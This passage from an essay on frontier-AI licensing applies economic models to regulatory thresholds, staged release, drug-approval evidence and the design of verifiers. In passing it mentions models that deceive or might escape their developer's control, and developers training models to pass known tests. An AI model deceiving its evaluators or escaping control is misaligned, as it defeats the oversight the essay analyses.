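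Data on millions more workers in the same occupations may not help much. To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers depend on the few occupations where AI exposure and the ability to work from home don't go together. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. AI exposure and the ability to work from home have a correlation of 0.77, which by a rough calculation makes the estimate of each effect about 1.6 times as uncertain as it would be if they were unrelated. Researchers also have no comparison group of employers without access to ChatGPT, because OpenAI released it to nearly everybody at once.

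This evidence would not meet the burden of proof for either a regulator or a developer. Neither study could identify which model was responsible, since both measure exposure to language models in general.

### What people gain from using AI

Benefits are also hard to measure after release, because many people use chatbots for free and sales figures miss most of what they gain. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. To estimate it, they offer people money to give the product up for a month and vary the sum at random. If most users refuse $20 but accept $200, a month's use is worth something in between to the typical user. In the best studies, researchers carry out some of the offers, so people have a reason to answer honestly.

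Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson applied this method to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). The average user wanted $98 to go without it for a month. Across 82 million American users and twelve months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, far more than the companies earned from these products. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

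These figures are good evidence that people like having AI, but weaker evidence that people are better off because it exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted about $59 to leave the video app TikTok for four weeks while their friends stayed. But the same students would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A survey measuring only the first amount would have counted TikTok as a benefit to students who would have preferred that nobody used it. A student who needs a chatbot to keep up with classmates who have one may also prefer that nobody had one.

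A survey of users also leaves out non-users, such as a pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter written with a chatbot, and it measures the value of having any chatbot rather than a particular one. Someone who wants $98 to give up every chatbot might accept $5 to swap one for a rival, and the $5 is the relevant figure for a decision about a single model.

Studies of firms can measure output directly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support staff at a company that gave workers an AI assistant at different times, which let them compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and beginners gained most. This is convincing evidence for one job at one company, with a model now several generations old.

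The gains are harder to find across whole economies. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that linked Danish workers' reports of using AI to official records. It found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

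A firm can become 15% more productive at one task and see almost no gain overall if that task is a small part of its work. Executives may also be poor judges of small changes. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own productivity.

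METR had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those may have been the tasks where AI helped most. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma for measurement, because the more useful a model becomes, the harder it is to find people who will go without it for a comparison.

### Which models can be taken back

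If a regulator establishes that a model does more harm than good, a developer that hosts the model can switch it off, replace it with an earlier one or make it refuse a particular kind of request. The change takes effect almost at once, because every request goes through the developer's servers.

A developer cannot switch off a model once its weights are public, because downloaded copies run without contacting the developer. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on private computers.

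A government could do somewhat more than Meta. It could order the developer and the large hosting sites to stop distributing the weights, and prosecute companies that went on using the model. That would keep the model away from most law-abiding users, but anyone who had saved a copy and meant to do harm would still have it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it, rename it and pass it on, so officials may not recognise it.

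Some users choose open weights because nobody can take them away. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers, for example, does not have to worry that the developer will retire it. But the regulator loses the chance to correct a mistake, and economists can put a value on that chance. Australia's planned rules include mandatory assessment of open models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

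Even with a hosted model, switching it off may not undo the harm. If AI has reduced hiring of young workers, withdrawing one company's model would barely help them, because employers would switch to a rival's. A government would have to act on the whole class of models or help the workers directly.

### What an after-release system would need

Regulators would first need to know who uses which models and for what. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues could distinguish work that people hand over to AI from work that AI helps them with only because Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude. Those data cover only one company, which collects them voluntarily and uses its own model to sort the conversations. A law could require every large developer to report usage by task and industry in a common format, with users' identities removed. If statisticians could link these reports to firms' payroll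 records, they could compare employers that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* also calls for detailed data on AI use at work, to separate its effects from those of remote work.

Some of the outcome data already exist. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) and ADP publish a monthly dashboard of employment by age and exposure to AI, which shows that measurement can be fast enough. But there is no record of AI use to compare with it.

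Incident reports need a deadline, but one that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have fixed only part of the Medicare delay. If a 15-day limit, like the one in California's law, had applied from 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. OpenAI would still have taken 55 days to notice the incident, so developers would also need a duty to check their models' activity regularly, including during training. The reports should go to an office that reads them immediately and can correct the first account as more facts arrive. HeadTopics says the Australian review recommended some protection from penalties for companies that report on time. That protection would make companies less reluctant to look for incidents.

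Making some organisations wait for the model, as in the lottery among hospitals and water companies, can create a comparison group. Withdrawing a model can also produce evidence. After Italy's data protection authority caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT there in 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that get around such blocks. The effects of a sudden loss of access can therefore be measured, but a national ban may not keep a comparison group away from the model for long.

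Delaying some firms' access to one model for a few months would reveal little about slow effects such as lost entry-level jobs, because those firms could buy a rival product. To measure these effects, developers would have to stagger access to a whole type of product, perhaps by industry or region, and some firms would lose business while they waited. A government might reasonably decide that this costs too much and accept weaker evidence.

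Finally, somebody has to decide by a fixed date whether the evidence calls for action. Before release, the regulator could name the outcomes it will examine, the size of effect that would lead it to act, and what it would then do. The first review might come after a month for cyberattacks and after two or three years for employment. Without a fixed date, a dispute like the one over young workers can go on indefinitely while the model stays in use.

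## What wrong refusals and wrong approvals cost

A regulator with a fixed deadline will sometimes have to decide on inconclusive evidence. It can then make a wrong approval, which licenses a model that does more harm than good, or a wrong refusal, which blocks or delays one that does more good than harm. How sure the regulator should be before it approves a model depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

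### How sure a regulator has to be

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that release would do more good than harm. Let *A* be the net harm a bad model would do if wrongly approved, and let *R* be the net good the public would lose if a good model were wrongly refused.

If the regulator approves, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. If it refuses, the expected cost is *p* × *R*. Approval is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *R*, which rearranges to:

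*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose a wrong approval costs $9 billion (*A*) and a wrong refusal costs $1 billion (*R*), so the regulator should approve a model only if the probability that it is good (*p*) is at least 0.9. A model with a *p* of 0.8 is probably good, but the regulator should refuse it, because approval has an expected cost of $1.8 billion and refusal only $0.8 billion. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and the regulator can withdraw it soon after trouble starts, *A* might fall to $1 billion. The threshold would then fall to 0.5, and the regulator should approve the same model on the same evidence. If the developer publishes the weights, the regulator can't withdraw the model, so *A* stays at $9 billion and the regulator should still refuse.

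The burden and standard of proof together set a threshold for release. Suppose the law requires 75% certainty. If the developer has the burden, it must show a 75% chance that the model would be a net benefit. If the government has the burden, it must show a 75% chance of net harm, so the model can be released unless its chance of net benefit is 25% or lower. A model whose chance is between 25% and 75% is therefore blocked under the first rule and released under the second.

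A threshold of *t* minimises the expected cost only if *A*/*R* equals *t*/(1 − *t*). In this example, putting the burden on the developer therefore treats a wrong approval as three times as bad as a wrong refusal, while putting it on the government treats it as a third as bad. The second ratio is hard to defend in a law about catastrophes, so supporters of putting the burden on the government would have to point to other harms, such as the risk that officials abuse a power to block models.

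Under a net-benefit test, the threshold falls as a model's benefits rise. If *A* is $9 billion, a model that could do $3 billion of good needs a *p* of at least 0.75, and one that could do $100 million of good needs about 0.99. A safety-only test applies the same limit to both models, so the legislature has to guess a typical model's benefits when it sets that limit.

### Unlimited losses and disputed probabilities

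The rule stops being useful when *A* is enormous. If a wrong approval would do a million times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the threshold is about 0.999999, and no test of an AI model can justify that much confidence. If the worst outcome is human extinction, some people would treat *A* as infinite. The threshold is then 1, and the regulator has to refuse a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction as well as a model with a one-in-ten chance. A fixed limit on the probability of disaster, like the limits British safety regulators use for industrial risks, at least separates those two models, though somebody still has to choose the limit.

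The rule also needs a value of *p* that people accept. Suppose a developer puts *p* at 0.95 and an outside critic puts it at 0.6. Both would favor release at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 they would disagree, and the outcome would depend on whose estimate counts under the law. Making wrong approvals easier to undo lowers the threshold, so it can settle some disputes without either side changing its estimate.

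As Carpenter and Ezell argued, nobody has a sound basis for putting a figure on some harms. A cautious regulator could collect a range of estimates and approve a model only if the lowest credible one passes the threshold. In practice, that gives a veto to the most pessimistic expert the regulator takes seriously.

### When it pays to wait

The regulator can also postpone the decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) analyses whether to develop a natural area when the loss would be permanent but building could wait. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk should sometimes postpone a project that looks worthwhile, because she may learn in the meantime that it would be a mistake. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open quasi-option value.

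In the earlier case, where *A* is $9 billion and *R* is $1 billion, a *p* of 0.92 would be just above the threshold. A three-month study would identify every bad model, but the delay would eliminate a fifth of a good model's benefits.

| Choice | Expected gain, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw the model | 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20 |
| Wait for the study, and release only a good model | 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74 |
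| Wait three months, learn nothing and release anyway | 0.92 × 0.8 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.02 |
| Release now, with a withdrawal power that cuts *A* to 1 | 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.84 |

Although the model passes the threshold, the regulator should wait for the study if the study is informative and the model can't be withdrawn later. A study that never rejects a good model is worth the delay if it catches slightly more than a quarter of the bad ones. If the regulator can effectively withdraw the model after release, releasing it immediately is better than waiting for even a perfect study.

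Delaying a release provides no new information if nobody runs tests in the meantime, or if the harm appears only when millions of people use the model. For example, a 30-day review can show whether a model can break into computer networks, but not how it will affect entry-level hiring. Waiting for a result is also pointless if it could not change the decision.

Officials may delay approval even when they aren't waiting for new information. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions outsiders will later judge using knowledge she didn't have. Errors have different consequences for her than for the public, so she applies the wrong threshold and limits or delays approval.

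A delay that reveals nothing about the model can still be useful if other people use it to prepare. Software companies can repair flaws in their software, which was the purpose of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. But delay can also do permanent harm. A patient may die before a useful model reaches her hospital, and a start-up may run out of money.

### Testing, approving and withdrawing

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) gives a more detailed economic model of these choices. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and evidence of whether it is good arrives gradually, from tests before release and from use afterwards. An ideal regulator would track the probability that the product is good and use three cut-offs. It would give up on an unreleased product if the probability fell below the lowest cut-off and approve it if the probability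 rose above the highest. It would withdraw a released product if the probability fell below the middle one.

With invented figures, the cut-offs might be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. A product with a probability of 0.6 would need more testing if it were unreleased but could stay on sale if people were already using it. Withdrawal is final in this model and ends both the benefits and the learning, so the regulator should tolerate more doubt about a product in use than about a new one. This gives some support to conditional drug approvals that stay in force while the evidence is mixed, but not to keeping a drug on sale after the evidence has turned clearly against it.

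The company in the model pays for the tests and earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Left alone, it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. The best way to control the company depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to other people:

- If the company captures the whole benefit, making it pay in full for any harm is enough, and it needs no approval.
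- If other people get a small share, the regulator should control approval and withdrawal at the ideal cut-offs and add some liability, because the company would otherwise spend too long testing products that ought to be abandoned.
- If other people get a large share, the company gives up on promising products too early. Liability would make this worse, so the law should shield approved products from lawsuits and set the approval and withdrawal standards below the ideal.

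Frontier AI as a whole might belong in the last group, since Collis and Brynjolfsson found that Americans valued generative AI at far more than its makers earned. But the case for liability is stronger for a new model that is only slightly better than its rivals, because it brings much less benefit to outsiders.

Henry and colleagues also assume that test results are public and that withdrawing a product costs nothing and stops the harm. In the main version of their analysis, harm builds up steadily while the product is on sale. These assumptions fail when a model's weights are published or when harm comes as a sudden catastrophe, so the case for lenient approval does not carry over to those situations. The paper gives aviation as an example of lenient approval and heavy liability. It notes that the Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, but liability did not prevent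 the two crashes that followed.

If withdrawing an approval is expensive, a regulator may do better to promise not to reconsider it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) works out when this is true for activities, such as company mergers, whose effects become clear only afterwards.

### Developers who underestimate the harm

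Economists have reached different conclusions about whether liability should accompany AI testing, and one group's own conclusions have differed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. When tests were cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even if developers could not pay for all the harm.

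The revised paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), emphasizes that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their models will do. The regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are. Liability then fails to make developers careful enough, because a developer that expects no harm does not expect to pay damages. A tax based on expected harm could in theory correct for the optimism, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

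The best policy in the 2026 version has two stages. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise, it lets the developer release the model to a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw it. This policy reaches the social optimum even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

The paper also gives a formula for the size of the trial. Suppose 100 million people might eventually use a model, and a trial with 10 million users would certainly reveal its effects. In one version of the formula, the chance that a smaller trial reveals them is the square root of its share of that 10 million, so 100,000 users give a 10% chance. If the harm to society per trial user is 50 times the benefit each member of the public can expect from an informative trial, the best trial has 100,000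 users. If the harm per user is half as large, the best trial has 400,000. A regulator should therefore accept a large trial when early harms are mild and a much smaller one when they are severe.

This is the strongest formal support for staged authorisation, and Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a real example of the kind of trial they describe. Their analysis rests on some generous assumptions. They measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator is right by definition whenever it disagrees with the developer. They also assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users and that withdrawal ends it, which would not hold for one user with a biological weapon. If nobody can reverse the first release, their two-stage policy becomes a single decision to approve the model only if its expected benefits are at least as large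 as its expected harms.

### The pace of adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. The technology makes output grow faster but may have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot go back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

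Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. In the paper's illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology then can't stop using it, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of an eventual one falls from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

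In the model, people should adopt a better technology more slowly, but only where the potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

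Acemoglu and Lensman's result is about how quickly schools, banks and hospitals should come to depend on AI in general. The 40 or 60 years are not a forecast, since they say the right values to use in the calculation are hugely uncertain. Nor are they a waiting period for a licence, since a frontier model is out of date within about 14 months. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage, and that keeping it out of the most dangerous industries for a time is better than no regulation. A licence for a general-purpose model cannot easily do that, since the same model serves every industry.

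The crucial assumption is that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few industries use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that if people discover harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, this argument applies when adoption is reversible. If it isn't, people may discover the harm only after it is too late to undo.

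*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends a cap on how far a company may expand a technology in each period, and the regulator raises or holds the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a company might be allowed to serve 1 million users this quarter and up to 10 million the next if no serious harm appears. The company may expand more slowly if it privately knows of a danger, and it faces no penalty for using its full allowance. Among all the policies the paper considers, this one gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or how much harm it is willing to ignore. If the technology can expand only in fixed steps, the cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

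This cap closely resembles the capped access in staged authorisation. Its level depends on the regulator's own estimates of benefit, harm and the speed of learning, so the mathematics alone cannot set it. The mathematics also assumes that the regulator can measure and limit the dangerous quantity, such as the number of users. For a model that might escape its developer's control, that quantity could be the model's capability.

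### What drug regulation cost patients

Drug regulation offers the best evidence on the size of both mistakes, and economists have argued about it for fifty years. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) studied the 1962 law that made companies prove new drugs were effective. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used the size of the market to estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, and concluded that the law explained the fall.

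He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, so their sales would have fallen faster than sales of drugs approved under the new law. He found little difference, which suggested that the law had kept few bad drugs off the market. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

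The weakest part of this argument is the inference from sales. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged Peltzman's method in a 1975 comment. Doctors can't stop prescribing a useless drug if they don't notice it is useless, and the FDA's later review of older drugs found about three in ten products ineffective. That figure doesn't completely refute Peltzman, because it counts products rather than sales, and the ineffective products may have sold poorly.

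Other critics doubted that the law caused the whole decline, since the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore probably explains a substantial part of the American decline.

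Counting new drugs also gives equal weight to a cure and a minor variation. David Dranove and David Meltzer found in 1994 that important drugs had increasingly reached the American market faster than unimportant ones. If the law mostly discouraged drugs that added little benefit, *R* was smaller than the fall from 40 to 16 suggests.

People often cite thalidomide as an example of what a wrong approval can cost. It injured about 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used the 1938 law to reject the company's evidence of safety. Thalidomide is therefore a strong argument for requiring proof of safety, but it has little bearing on whether to require proof of benefit.

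Better evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that shortened FDA reviews by letting the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. Their upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 life-years, which counts all those lost to drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. So the FDA could then reduce wrong refusals with an acceptable amount of harm. But it did so by reviewing the same evidence faster, and the study doesn't show that patients would have benefited if companies had supplied less evidence.

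The best threshold also varies between diseases. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the chance that would minimise the total expected harm to patients, counting both the side effects of approved drugs that don't work and the suffering that rejected drugs would have prevented. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best chance was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the FDA's usual standard was slightly too lenient.

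These percentages are not the same as 1 − *p*, because *p* also depends on how promising the drug was before the trial. Suppose a trial detects 90% of drugs that work and wrongly passes 2.5% of those that don't. If half of the drugs entering such trials work, a drug that passes has a 97% chance of working. If only a tenth of them work, the chance is 80%. Likewise, a regulator that demanded the same test result from every AI model would apply a different threshold to each.

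Isakov and colleagues could match the standard to the disease because a drug trial concerns one disease at a time. A decision to release a frontier model covers all its uses, from helping researchers treat pancreatic cancer to writing advertisements. A dying patient also accepts a drug's risks for herself, while many of the people a dangerous model might harm have not accepted its risks.

### Putting numbers on a frontier model

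To estimate *R*, a regulator would have to know how much better the new model is than the best one already available, and how long it would stay better. Suppose the model would be worth $10 billion a year more to the public than its nearest rival and would stay current for 14 months. Refusing it would cost the public about $11.7 billion if no other company could match it in that time, but only about $3.3 billion if another company released an equally good model after four months.

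But the rival's model may bring the same danger. If the rival is abroad and outside the licensing law, refusal postpones the harm as well as the benefit. *A* and *R* then both shrink, and if they shrink in the same proportion, the threshold doesn't change. If the rival also needs a licence, the regulator can approve its model if it is safe and refuse it if it is dangerous. The public then soon gets the benefit from the rival without the harm, so *R* shrinks but *A* doesn't, and the regulator should require more certainty. This reasoning applies only when the regulator refuses one developer. If it refuses every model of that quality, the public loses the full benefit for as long as the refusals continue.

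*A* is harder to estimate because most of it may come from very unlikely events. For example, a model's only serious danger might be an epidemic that would kill a million people. At $13 million per death, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation puts on preventing one, *A* is $13 trillion. If *R* is $3.3 billion, the regulator should approve the model only if the chance of the epidemic is below about 1 in 4,000. If no rival is coming and *R* is $11.7 billion, it can accept a chance of up to about 1 in 1,100.

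The regulator could not determine from any existing test which side of either line the model is on. The trial by Hong and colleagues could not settle whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Even with a precise answer, the regulator would have to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic, how many of them would fail without the model, and how quickly doctors would contain the outbreak. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

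The regulator could learn more about *R* by studying places and periods in which people went without a model. For example, Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 but didn't reach iPhones in the European Union until the following spring. An interruption like the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 could also help, if researchers recorded how much work customers lost and how soon they found a substitute.

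The regulator could check its estimates of *p* by recording one for every application. If the estimates are accurate, about 19 in 20 of the models it approved at 0.95 should turn out to do more good than harm. It could not check the models it refused at 0.7 this way unless another country had allowed their release, because otherwise nobody would have used them.

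## Who supplies the evidence and who decides

Anyone who estimates a model's benefits and harms has to rely mostly on evidence from its developer, which profits from releasing it. The developer ran the first tests, knows which ones it abandoned, and keeps the records of how people use the model.

Under all four positions on licensing, the developer controls much of the evidence about its model. A developer that must prove benefit can run its trial in the hospital where the model does best, and one that must prove safety can leave out the test its model failed. If release comes first, victims and officials often need the developer's records to find out what went wrong. Services Australia, for example, learned of the breach of its website only when OpenAI emailed it 84 days later. Under staged authorisation, much of the evidence about early users comes from the company that wants to add more.

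A developer can mislead a regulator about safety, just as it can about benefit, by reporting only its best trial results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one safety test. If the developer runs five independent tests and submits only the best result, there is an 83% chance that the submitted result is a pass.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps get evidence disclosed. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers know a seller has information and could prove it, they will take silence as bad news, so the seller discloses it. In the same way, a developer that withholds a required result loses its case. But this works only if the regulator knows the result exists. A developer that ran an optional test in private and got a bad result can act as if it never ran it.

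### Making evidence harder to hide

One remedy is for the regulator and the developer to agree on the tests in advance, and for the developer to report every result. The dangerous model would then have only about a 1 in 400 chance of passing all five. The pass mark has to allow for chance failures, though, since a safe model that passes each test 95% of the time would still fail at least one nearly a quarter of the time. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to answer them, so the regulator should announce the subjects and the pass mark but keep the questions secret.

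Assessors also need to see more than the developer's report. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give their outside verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. It also warns that wider access would create a security risk, because a body that can examine every company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

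Penalties can deter concealment if they are large enough. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it relied partly on information from Boeing. Boeing agreed to a settlement of about $2.5 billion, which included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and mostly went to compensating airlines.

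Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that denied its verifier access could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. If hiding a result brought in an extra $1 billion and the developer expected a 1 in 4 chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the developer. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime, which may deter executives more than a fine on the company. But if the law punishes developers for bad results as well as for hiding results, they will avoid tests that might produce bad results.

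The remedy with the best experimental support is to stop applicants from choosing their own assessors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when 59% were (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). For a second group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

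The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. Measuring a chimney's smoke a second time is also much easier than repeating an AI model test whose result depends on the tester's skill. Random assignment needs a pool of assessors who are about equally good, and few people outside the companies can test frontier models well. An official who picks the assessor could match skills to the model, but could also pick a friendly or hostile assessor.

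### Agencies, paid verifiers and an industry body

The United States already has a small government body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It doesn't need developers' fees, but it depends on politicians. Martijn Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that CAISI's remit has shifted with the administration and that the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Michelle De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

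The FRONTIER Act would instead license private firms, called independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The department could order a repeat assessment and would revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious weaknesses.

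But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and a strict verifier might lose the client. The bill forbids developers to make the pay of their annual compliance auditors, who are a separate group, depend on the results, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the department. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim can show with clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection would attract more firms to the work, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

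Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a third arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, and test those models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception.

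Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before developers could offer them in the United States. The body would initially consult the leading developers about the tests and later write secret ones of its own. It might update the tests every quarter. It could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers became serious enough.

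| | Government agency | Licensed verifiers (original FRONTIER Act) | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Taxes | Fees from the developer under assessment | Mostly the AI industry |
| Independence | Strong from industry, weak from ministers unless the law protects it | Conflict rules and licensing, but the developer picks the verifier | Independent experts on the board, under federal oversight |
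| Access | Voluntary now, though a law could compel it | Compulsory for the largest developers | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release |
| Power to block | Only if Congress grants it | None, but must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours | None at first; later, a failed model could not enter the US market |
| Capacity | Classified knowledge, but lower pay than industry | Depends on how many qualified firms apply | Enough money for skilled staff and large-scale testing, if companies keep paying |
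| Benefits | Possible with help from other agencies | The law asks for a comparison but not for skill in measuring benefits | Not part of the tests |

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They would have people paid with non-industry money write the standards, companies fund shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public evaluate the models. Companies would have to commit both money and access for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This division removes more of the conflict of interest than a board with independent members does, because the companies would have no financial influence over the people who define "safe". Its drawback is that three organisations would have to agree before anyone could finish a test in 30 days.

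Public supervision doesn't guarantee competence. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his fraud, and the SEC, a government agency, missed it too despite detailed warnings.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's proposal within about a day, according to TechCentral, while Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block models. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering something similar. A draft executive order then circulated inside the government but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The law may be one obstacle, since the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, according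 to Fortune (2026). In October, Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton's task force might still let the industry set up a self-regulatory body. Under the September accord, companies will hire their own outside auditors, roughly the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

None of the three institutions is ready to judge benefits. A government agency could do it most credibly, because it could ask health officials to oversee a hospital trial and official statisticians to study jobs. But CAISI, like the National Security Agency, currently examines models for dangers. The FRONTIER Act calls for verifiers to weigh benefits, but a firm applying for a verifier's licence has to explain only how it would assess a developer's risk management. It could therefore get a licence without employing anyone who has measured a benefit. Hassabis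 limits his institution to technical dangers and says technologists alone should not settle the wider economic questions.

Developer funding is also a more serious problem for judging benefits than for judging dangers. If an assessor misses a weakness in a model's safeguards, an outside researcher may find it within days and embarrass the assessor. But probably nobody will pay for the trial that would show an assessor exaggerated how much time the model saves nurses.

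Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They want protected funding for assessing effects on people's rights, and seats on the body for allied governments and public interest groups. Such assessments would identify more harms but would not measure benefits. The seats also matter for judging benefits, because an American body might consider how losing access to a model would hurt American users but not how it would hurt a hospital in South Africa.

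### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

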